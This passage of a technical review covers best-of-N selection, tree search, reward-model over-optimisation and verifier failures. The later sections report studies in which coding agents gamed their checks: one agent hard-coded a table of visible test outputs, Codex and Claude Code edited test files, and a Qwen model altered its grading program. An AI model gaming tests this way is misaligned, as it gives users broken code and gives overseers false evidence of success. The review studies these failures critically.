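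Another remedy is to let the program undo steps. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a method that moves randomly through the tree of prefixes, adding a step or deleting the last one with probabilities that depend on the scores and the base model. This helps when the scorer detects a mistake one step too late to prevent it, because the program can still delete the bad step. The method is designed to sample good answers in the right proportions, not to find the highest score. In a test on generating balanced brackets, it achieved a better combination of accuracy and variety than block best-of-N.

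### Tree search compared with best-of-N

Tree search can return to a prefix it passed over, so it might avoid the worst failures of beam search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested this on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the process reward model released with it.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Text generated (best-of-8 = 1) |
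|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 1 |
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% | 1 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant, but the searches generated far more text. Monte Carlo tree search had a lower average because of one test, a set of science and mathematics questions called MMLU-STEM, on which it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that test, it would have averaged 73.0% against 72.6%, a small gain for 11 times the computing. Best-first search did so badly partly because it reached a finished answer only 53% of the time.

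Cinquin and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to unreliable scores for early steps. The reward model's scores correlated with whether the answer was correct at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N performed best when it used only the score of the last step, where the reward model is most reliable. Monte Carlo tree search also relies on the scores of finished answers, which may be why it ranked well among the search methods. The study tested only one base model and one reward model, so a better scorer of early steps could change the result.

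### Where guided search helps

Search most clearly beats best-of-N on moderately hard problems with a small budget. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S*. Beam search did much better with small budgets, but often fell behind as the budget grew to 256 answers.

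The result depended on how often the base model could solve a problem by itself. On easier problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. This is probably because best-of-N already has correct answers to choose from, so stronger selection mainly exploits the scorer's mistakes. On harder problems, beam search was consistently better, though neither method made much progress on the very hardest. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, which uses the most computing per step, generally did worst for the same budget.

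Snell and colleagues also chose a search method for each level of problem difficulty. With 16 answers, this approach nearly matched best-of-N with 64 answers. However, they estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers and did not count that computation in the comparison.

The quality of the scorer matters at least as much as the search method. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared two scorers in the same beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. When the search scored 16 prefixes at each step and kept four, a process reward model raised accuracy over a single attempt by 3.4 to 8.9 points for three small models. Scoring by the base model's own confidence made no difference for one model and lowered accuracy by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two. The experiment did not include best-of-N, so it does not show that searching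 was better than scoring finished answers.

In the same paper, Dalal and colleagues derive a limit on how many prefixes a search should compare at once, and they expect search to do harm past it. The limit is 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is the true lead of the one correct prefix and σ is the standard deviation of the scoring error. It is between two and three when Δ = σ and about 16 when Δ = 2.33σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. But in their model the highest-scoring prefix is always more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen one, so random error alone can't explain the drops of 5.4 and 3.9 points. Confidence scores must have favoured bad steps over good ones.

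Other comparisons of scorers gave similar results. When Khalifa and colleagues used scorers to guide a beam search on 100 MATH problems, the smallest version of ThinkPRM, their generative verifier, beat a conventional process reward model built on the same base model by about 5 points. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reported a gap of 4.9 points between its own scorer and a value model trained only on final answers, when the search kept four prefixes and tried 12 continuations of each.

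A good scorer can also make up for a much smaller base model. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B with guided search was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. Evidence from open-ended tasks is weaker. Zhang and colleagues also used their graders for medical and scientific answers to score unfinished answers. Guided search improved in every setting as it generated more continuations, and it usually did better than answering directly. But with Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, it did worse than answering directly, particularly when the budget was small.

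## Measured over-optimisation of learned scorers

The theory explains how a larger N can lower true quality, but it can't predict where the decline begins for a particular scorer. To find out, researchers need many candidates for each prompt and a measure of true quality that doesn't come from the scorer. Human judgement is the obvious measure, but it is so expensive that most experiments have used known answers or a second reward model instead.

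### Early results on summaries and school mathematics

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, selected the highest-scoring one, and asked human labellers how it compared with a summary by the post's author. They tried three reward models and ROUGE as scorers. ROUGE is an older automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping at a smaller N and a much lower level of quality than selecting by any of the reward models, and quality then fell much faster.

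The reward models also had flaws. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, the smaller reward model scored the original summary above a copy with "What should I do?" added to the end only 34.3% of the time. It probably learned this bias from the many other Reddit posts that do ask for advice.

Stiennon and colleagues saw the clearest decline when they used reinforcement learning to train the summariser on an earlier reward model's scores. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores corresponded to worse summaries. One of these models reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point, which selection alone could never do. Best-of-2,048 reaches only 6.6 nats.

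In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that best-of-N accuracy on problems with known answers can fall when there are too many candidates. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to solve the grade-school problems of GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a verifier of the same size to predict which were correct. On test problems, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the greater chance of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" in a longer search. They used 100 candidates in most experiments because that gave most of the benefit with much less computing.

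They also chose the final answer by taking a vote among the highest-ranked solutions, which protects against the scorer overrating a single one. With 100 candidates, it was best to include only the top three to five in the vote, but with 3,200 the best number was about 30.

### How one pool of answers gives a result for every N

Measuring best-of-400 directly takes 400 new answers for every trial, and measuring best-of-200 as well takes another 200 per trial. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a method that needs far fewer answers, which later studies adopted. The researcher draws one large pool of P answers to a prompt and considers every set of n answers from it. The average quality of the highest-scoring answer in each set is an unbiased estimate of best-of-n quality, for any n up to P.

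A program doesn't have to go through the sets one at a time. If it sorts the pool from the lowest score to the highest, the answer in position i wins exactly those sets whose other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such sets out of C(P, n), so the estimate is

Σ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(P, n) × (quality of answer i), summed from i = n to P.

Among the eight attempts at 487 + 356 + 279, the highest score, 0.90, belongs to a wrong answer, and the next two, 0.81 and 0.77, belong to the two right ones. Of the 70 possible sets of four attempts, best-of-4 picks the answer scoring 0.81 in C(6, 3) = 20 and the one scoring 0.77 in C(5, 3) = 10. It is therefore right in 30 of the 70 sets, or 43% of the time.

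| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n correct | 25% | 39% | 45% | 43% | 36% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

The eight scored answers are enough to show the whole rise and fall, but the figure for n = 8 depends entirely on the top-scoring answer because there is only one set of eight. Researchers reduce this problem by averaging over many prompts, but such a curve is always least reliable at the largest values of n.

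Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, to predict how much people would like the answers of WebGPT, their web-browsing system. They couldn't rely on the winning scores because selection inflates them. The second model's predictions matched human preferences well for N up to 64. They expected the predictions to become too optimistic at larger N, because strong enough selection would eventually inflate the second model's scores too.

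### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced all human judgements with a 6-billion-parameter reward model so that they could measure far more. They treated its score as the true quality of an answer and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher score. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used each scorer to select among a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's answers to the sort of varied requests people send to a chatbot.

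As N grew, the average gain in true quality over the base model closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

KL is log N − (N−1)/N, as before, and α and β are constants fitted to each scorer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with 60,000 candidates, which is much better evidence for the formula than fitting it to those results afterwards would have been.

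The constant α is the initial rate at which quality rises with d, and β determines how quickly the scorer's errors cancel the gains. If quality were normally distributed, a perfect scorer would have an α of roughly √2 and a β near zero, because best-of-N would come close to the limit of √(2·KL) standard deviations. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall in α to the winner's curse, and most of β to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data.

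The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero at d = α/β. That is twice the value of d at the peak, and so four times the KL divergence. The number of candidates rises far more than fourfold. For a scorer whose curve peaks at N = 100, the formula gives:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 66% |
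| 16 | 1.84 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |
| 5.2 million | 14.5 | 0% |

If this curve holds, choosing an N ten times too large wastes a lot of computing but loses only 8% of the gain. The decline is much gentler than in the earlier example with 1% worthless answers, where best-of-256 did far worse than a single attempt. Averaging over prompts may partly explain the difference, since quality can peak at a different N for each prompt.

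Results on individual prompts can be erratic. Gao and colleagues show which answers a 12-million-parameter scorer selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Selected answer | Score | True quality according to the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
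| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-N selected the right answer at N = 10, but at larger N it selected a series of wrong answers with higher scores. The stand-in also mistakenly rated the pothole above the sponge. By the experiment's own measure, best-of-30,000 was the most successful setting for this riddle.

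### What moves the peak

With larger scorers, quality peaked after more selection and at a higher level, because β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak for one size of scorer from the results for others.

More training data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons substantially improved the quality of the selected answers, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues didn't find a formula for the effect of data as neat as the one for scorer size. They found weak evidence that scorers that predict held-out labels equally well also withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that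 holds more widely, developers could compare scorers from the same setup without running best-of-N.

The size of the base model had little effect on where quality peaked. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and therefore at almost the same N. The gap between score and true quality was also nearly the same. The experiment tested only two sizes of base model, so it does not establish a general rule.

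### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also used the same scorers to train the base model with reinforcement learning. True quality again rose and then fell, but the best-fitting formula was R = d(α − β·log d), where α was about the same for every size of scorer.

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In best-of-N, it grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. Much of the divergence in reinforcement learning has no effect on the score. Equal divergence therefore doesn't mean that two methods have exploited a scorer equally, and a divergence limit that is safe for one may be far too strict or too loose for the other.

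Best-of-N and reinforcement learning look more alike when compared at equal scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the score than best-of-N to produce the same rise in true quality, but its true quality peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human labellers judged summaries from the two methods to be about equally good when their average scores were equal.

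A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard in training, raised the model's score at a given divergence but not its true quality. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their formula also suggests that collecting new labels during training would help. If a developer splits the same total d into k equal stages and trains a new scorer before each, the predicted gain rises by β·d·log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same throughout, which the experiments didn't test. In this calculation, retraining also leaves the α term unchanged, so new labels wouldn't remove the winner's curse.

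### What the stand-in leaves out

No person judged an answer in these experiments, so the results show only how a scorer fails to match the reward model that labelled its training data. They don't show how that reward model fails to match people's judgements, or how people's choices differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work.

The scorers and the stand-in were also built on the same GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. An answer that exploited a shared mistake would have counted as a real improvement. If such mistakes are common, the curves understate over-optimisation.

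Gao and colleagues add that their base models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can. Current models are far more capable than the GPT-3 models of 2022, so extrapolating these curves to them is riskier than the good fit suggests.

### How much selection a given amount of data supports

The missing formula for data came in September 2026 from Aouad and colleagues. It combines the two limits on the gain described earlier, one set by the training data and the other by the KL divergence. If M is the number of comparisons, p the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt, and K the KL divergence, then in standard deviations

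gain ≤ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The gain is therefore roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the amount of relevant data. More candidates can improve the answers only until K reaches log M. After that, further improvement requires more comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues recommend raising K in step with log(pM). A smaller K leaves unused some of what the scorer has learned, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so this means raising N in proportion to the amount of data.

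However, the recommendation doesn't include a value for N. Nobody can observe p directly, and even if p is known, the theory leaves a wide range for N. Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve gains close to √(2·min(K, log(p√(2M)))), which has √M where the upper limit has M. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, this formula stops increasing with K at N ≈ 2,100, while the upper limit stops at N ≈ 1.6 million.

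The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. Its scorer makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so the average score of the selected answers equals their average quality, and the gain levels off without declining. Real scorers have errors that the theory leaves out.

To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers from a small Qwen model to 1,000 user prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. The scorers had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers sampled 8,192 answers and used the estimator from WebGPT to calculate the result for smaller N. They then recorded the highest average quality that each scorer reached at any N.

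For the smallest scorer, the researchers trained ten versions on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the log M curve fitted slightly better for this scorer, at 95.4% against 95.1% for √(log M). Without label noise, the √(log M) curve had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger scorers.

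The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a straight-line function of log M over this range. They would diverge with much more data. If the square-root form is right, going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million should add 59% as much quality as going from 600 to 300,000. If the log M form is right, it should add 74% as much. Both forms predict steeply diminishing returns, so that conclusion is safer than choosing one form over the other.

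Other parts of the law have less support. The researchers fitted the peak quality, not the N at which it occurs, so the fits don't directly test the advice on how far to optimise. They also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Recent reward models and human ratings

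Declines in accuracy have been hard to find with newer reward models at moderate N. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, accuracy didn't fall by a statistically significant amount in any of the eight combinations of dataset and reward model. They also examined 65 combinations of task and reward model in a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following exact instructions. Bad answers at the very top of the ranking were rarely a problem, and every such failure was in coding.

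These results are compatible with the curve of Gao and colleagues. If quality peaked at N = 64, the formula would predict a loss of 4% of the gain at N = 256, which a test with 500 problems could easily miss. Results at small N also can't rule out over-optimisation at larger N. A flaw that affects only the top 0.01% of answers would appear in about 2.5% of sets of 256 answers, but in 63% of sets of 10,000.

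Gui and colleagues did produce a clear decline by changing a reward model's input. When they gave the model, Tulu, the MATH-500 answers without the questions, the best N dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy at N = 256 was 6 points below the peak. The significant decline disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual conversation layout, which suggests that much of the decline came from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing question. A developer could cause the same problem just by formatting the scorer's input differently from its training data.

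All of this evidence uses answers a program can check. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used human ratings instead. They sampled up to 1,024 translations of each passage from Qwen models of five sizes and chose among them with a small model trained to estimate translation quality. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 passages translated from English into Japanese. They gave an existing human translation an average rating of 73.5.

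| Base model (parameters) | Rating at N = 1 | Rating at N = 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Ratings rose for every model, and the largest models gained least, much as Gao and colleagues had found with their stand-in. But the annotators rated only the two extremes, so quality could have peaked in between. Automatic measures gave conflicting results and don't settle the question. Averaged over six language pairs, measures of word overlap with a reference translation peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, while learned measures kept rising up to 1,024.

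Selection appears to have harmed translations from English into Icelandic, a language in which the base models were trained on much less text. Word overlap fell sharply for every model except the largest, and Tan and colleagues found that many of the selected translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. The scorer still gave these translations high scores, as did the separate learned measures that the researchers had chosen as a check. An experiment that used one of those measures in place of human judgement would have counted the mixed-language translations as an improvement.

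## Resampling until a check is passed, and wrong answers that pass

Unit tests, answer checkers and proof checkers score each candidate as either pass or fail. Length and a confident tone don't affect these scores as they can a learned scorer's, but a wrong answer that passes gets the same score as a correct one.

With a check of this kind, a program doesn't have to fix the number of candidates in advance. It can use *rejection sampling*, drawing candidates one at a time and returning the first that passes. Developers also use this method to collect training data.

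### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a fraction p of the base model's samples is correct and passes, a fraction f is wrong but passes, and the rest fail. The program returns a correct answer on draw k if k − 1 failures come first, which has probability (1 − p − f)^(k−1) · p. Adding this up over every possible k gives

accuracy = p / (p + f).

The budget doesn't appear in the formula because failed draws only delay the result. With p = 10% and f = 5%, the program needs 6.7 draws on average and is right 67% of the time. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time in one attempt is still more accurate, no matter how many samples the weaker one gets.

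If the program gives up after N draws, the results for this example are:

| Maximum draws | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 18.5% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| 20 | 64.1% | 32.0% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 33.3% | under 0.1% |

If every correct answer passes the check, best-of-N with ties broken at random is exactly as accurate as resampling up to N times until an answer passes. On any one question, accuracy levels off as N grows but never falls, unlike in the examples of over-optimisation. Better tests raise this ceiling. Cutting f from 5% to 1% would lift it from 67% to 91%.

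### Weak tests and weak models

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The unit tests in both miss many errors, so other researchers had released versions with far more tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to accept programs and the extended ones to check whether those programs were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

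The weaker a model was in a single attempt, the more often its passing programs were wrong. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, the strong model in the comparison, even with unlimited attempts. This follows partly from the formula, because a smaller p lowers the ceiling even if f stays the same. The effect came mostly from a subset of exercises with poor tests. In one exercise, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list, and a faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

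Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave each correct program a reward of 1, each wrong program that passed a penalty of between 0 and 8, and a score of 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

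The low limits come from mixing easy and hard exercises. Suppose half the exercises are easy, with 80% of samples correct and no wrong answers passing, while on the other half 1% of samples are correct and 2% are wrong but pass. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer that passes, the average reward per exercise is 0.37 for one attempt, peaks at 0.41 for two, drops to 0.19 for ten, and is negative from 19 onwards. After the first few attempts, only the hard exercises remain unsolved, and on those a pass is more likely to be wrong than right.

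The finding that the best number of attempts is often below 10 therefore depends on the penalty for wrong answers that pass. Without a penalty, more attempts do no harm beyond the computing they use. When the penalty was low, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the formula applies to any model and any test that lets wrong answers through.

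### How passes accumulate, and faulty tests

A high pass@N doesn't reveal how many of the passing answers are right. Brown and colleagues found that pass@N for k attempts often follows

pass@k ≈ e^(a·k^b),

where a and b are negative constants fitted to each model and set of problems. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a curve through the earlier figures for one and 250 attempts has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It gives 27% at five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%.

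The growth can be very large when a model starts near zero. On the competitive-programming problems of CodeContests, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of these problems with 10,000 attempts, so repeated sampling doesn't always make up for missing ability.

Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which can pass and fail the same code on different runs. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a solution that doesn't sort the items passes only when they happen to come out in the expected order. Repeated sampling makes it much more likely that at least one wrong fix will pass by luck. If a flaky test passes a wrong fix one time in 50, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 250 wrong fixes will pass. Brown and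 colleagues got similar results without the affected problems, so the flaky tests had little effect here.

The CodeContests tests instead rejected some correct programs. Of 122 problems with known Python solutions, 35 had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. Others used invalid inputs, such as zero where the problem specified a positive number.

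If no wrong answer can pass, a test that rejects some correct ones only increases the number of samples needed. If wrong answers can pass, rejecting correct ones also lowers the ceiling on accuracy. In the example with p = 10% and f = 5%, a test that rejected half the correct answers would reduce p to 5% and the ceiling from 67% to 50%.

Newer benchmarks still have both faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer programming tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the problem engineers identified most often was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The corresponding figure from OpenAI's automated review was 4.1%. Other tests demanded details that the task description never mentioned.

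### Coding agents that pass the tests and miss the specification

A coding agent can edit many files and run the tests as it works. Its final code may pass every test and still not do what the user asked, because the tests cover only part of the specification.

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluator METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the AI approval rates by 68% to allow for reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

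Many of the rejected changes worked, so half isn't an estimate of f. The maintainers objected to poor style as well as to code that broke other features or failed to fix the bug. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would. But a user who wants code that a project will accept gets much less from repeated sampling than they would expect from the pass rate.

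To find requirements that agents missed, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) wrote two sets of tests for each of the 30 large programming tasks in *SpecBench*, which range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run the visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features in ways the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test does both in one query.

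Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests, but results on the hidden ones varied widely. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each feature worked alone but couldn't use the others' results. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

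In one case, selection made the result much worse. An agent asked to write a C compiler produced a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it produced a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because it scored higher, and best-of-N would have done the same.

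Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That label seems too broad, because combining features is harder than implementing them separately, so an honest programmer with limited skill would also do worse on the hidden tests. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures involved features that didn't work together or unusual inputs.

When Zhao and colleagues gave the agents additional visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. More search steps didn't reliably close the gap either.

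Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied more blatant cheating in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents programming problems in an environment that made it easy to edit the test files or write code that recognised the test inputs. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated openly on some problems. A language model that reviewed the solutions detected clear cases very well, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests were more useful in SpecBench because most of its faulty programs were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with no obvious trick for a reviewer to notice.

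Tests that run only on the finished code can't show how an agent wrote it. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team automatically checked complete runs for suspicious behaviour. On training tasks, one Qwen model fitted its code to the visible tests 30% of the time, altered the grading program 8% of the time, and retrieved an existing solution 4% of the time.

The runs that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. Those that altered the grading program passed only 41% of the time, perhaps because the model did this mainly on tasks it couldn't solve. A retrieved solution may well be correct, so retrieval inflates a benchmark score more than it misleads a user who has that particular bug. But retrieval won't help with a new bug that nobody has fixed. Training a model on test results can encourage all these behaviours, whereas selection can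 only favour the ones the model already has.

### What the ROC curve determines

Many pass-or-fail checks apply a threshold to a finer score. For example, a grader might score answers from 0 to 10, and the program might accept those scoring 8 or more. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong answers, but usually more correct ones too. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots this trade-off, with one point for each threshold. Its vertical axis, T, is the share of correct answers that pass, and its horizontal axis, F, is the share of wrong answers that pass. The strictest thresholds are at the left end of the curve, and accepting every answer gives the top right corner, where T = F = 1.

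Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a given question, this curve and the base model's accuracy fully determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N. If the base model is right with probability π, then p = πT and f = (1 − π)F. Rejection sampling therefore has an accuracy of

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

For best-of-N, the accuracy is

1 − N(1 − π) ∫₀¹ [π(1 − T(F)) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]^(N−1) dF.

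The integral term is the chance that the winner is wrong. Any of the N candidates can win, and each is wrong with probability 1 − π. The expression in square brackets is the chance that another candidate scores lower than a wrong answer at position F.

With two candidates, the only property of the curve that affects the result is the area under it, which is the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one, with ties counting as half. As N grows, the result depends more and more on the left end of the curve, where only the highest-scoring answers pass.

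Suppose the base model is right 30% of the time, and two scorers each divide its answers into a high group and a low group. Scorer A puts all the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones in the high group. Scorer B puts 80% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones in the high group. Both rank a correct answer above a wrong one 90% of the time.

| N | Best-of-N accuracy with scorer A | Best-of-N accuracy with scorer B |
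|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% |
| 4 | 61% | 69% |
| 8 | 68% | 90% |
| 16 | 68% | 99% |
| No limit | 68% | 100% |

An experiment that stopped at N = 2 would find no difference between these scorers. Dorner and colleagues proved that the problem is general. For any scorer whose best-of-N accuracy tends to less than 100%, and any N that an experiment reaches, there are other scorers that give almost identical results up to that N, including one with which accuracy eventually falls to zero and another with which it rises to 100%.

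The result is less extreme if the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. Answers with higher scores are then at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores, so best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows, though small-N results still can't show how high it will rise.

Under the same condition, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. With scorer B, accepting only the high group takes 4.2 draws on average and always gives a correct answer, while best-of-4 is right 69% of the time. Rejection sampling draws until it finds a good candidate, whereas best-of-N always draws the same number. The advantage disappears as the number of samples grows, because both methods approach the same limit.

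The comparison counts samples but ignores waiting time. Best-of-N can generate all its candidates at once, whereas rejection sampling has to check each answer before generating another. Rejection sampling also needs a suitable threshold. The theorem covers one question at a time, with answers that are either right or wrong.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with small and medium-sized Qwen3 and Llama models as base models and graders. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions, and their predictions closely matched the accuracy of both methods. They used the same answers to estimate the ROC curves and to simulate the two methods, so the close match is little evidence of how well a curve estimated on some answers would predict results on new ones.

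They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K test set and on MATH-500. Rejection sampling did better at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, graders with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few samples, but a gap opened as the number of samples grew. Testing graders only at a small N can therefore miss differences that appear at a large N.

### Proof checkers and wrong statements

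A proof checker brings f close to zero. A small program in Lean called the kernel checks every step of a formal proof, so a candidate proof can't pass just by looking convincing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark built on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, counts a problem as solved only if Lean accepts a proof of the conjecture or of its negation.

The kernel can also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, that Lean accepted because of a bug. Three days later, another user reported the cause, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the bug could also get invalid proofs past Comparator, a tool that benchmarks use to verify submitted proofs.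 A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a proof could exploit the Lean bug together with a different bug in nanoda. By September, AI-assisted testing had uncovered three more kernel bugs, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists as fixed.

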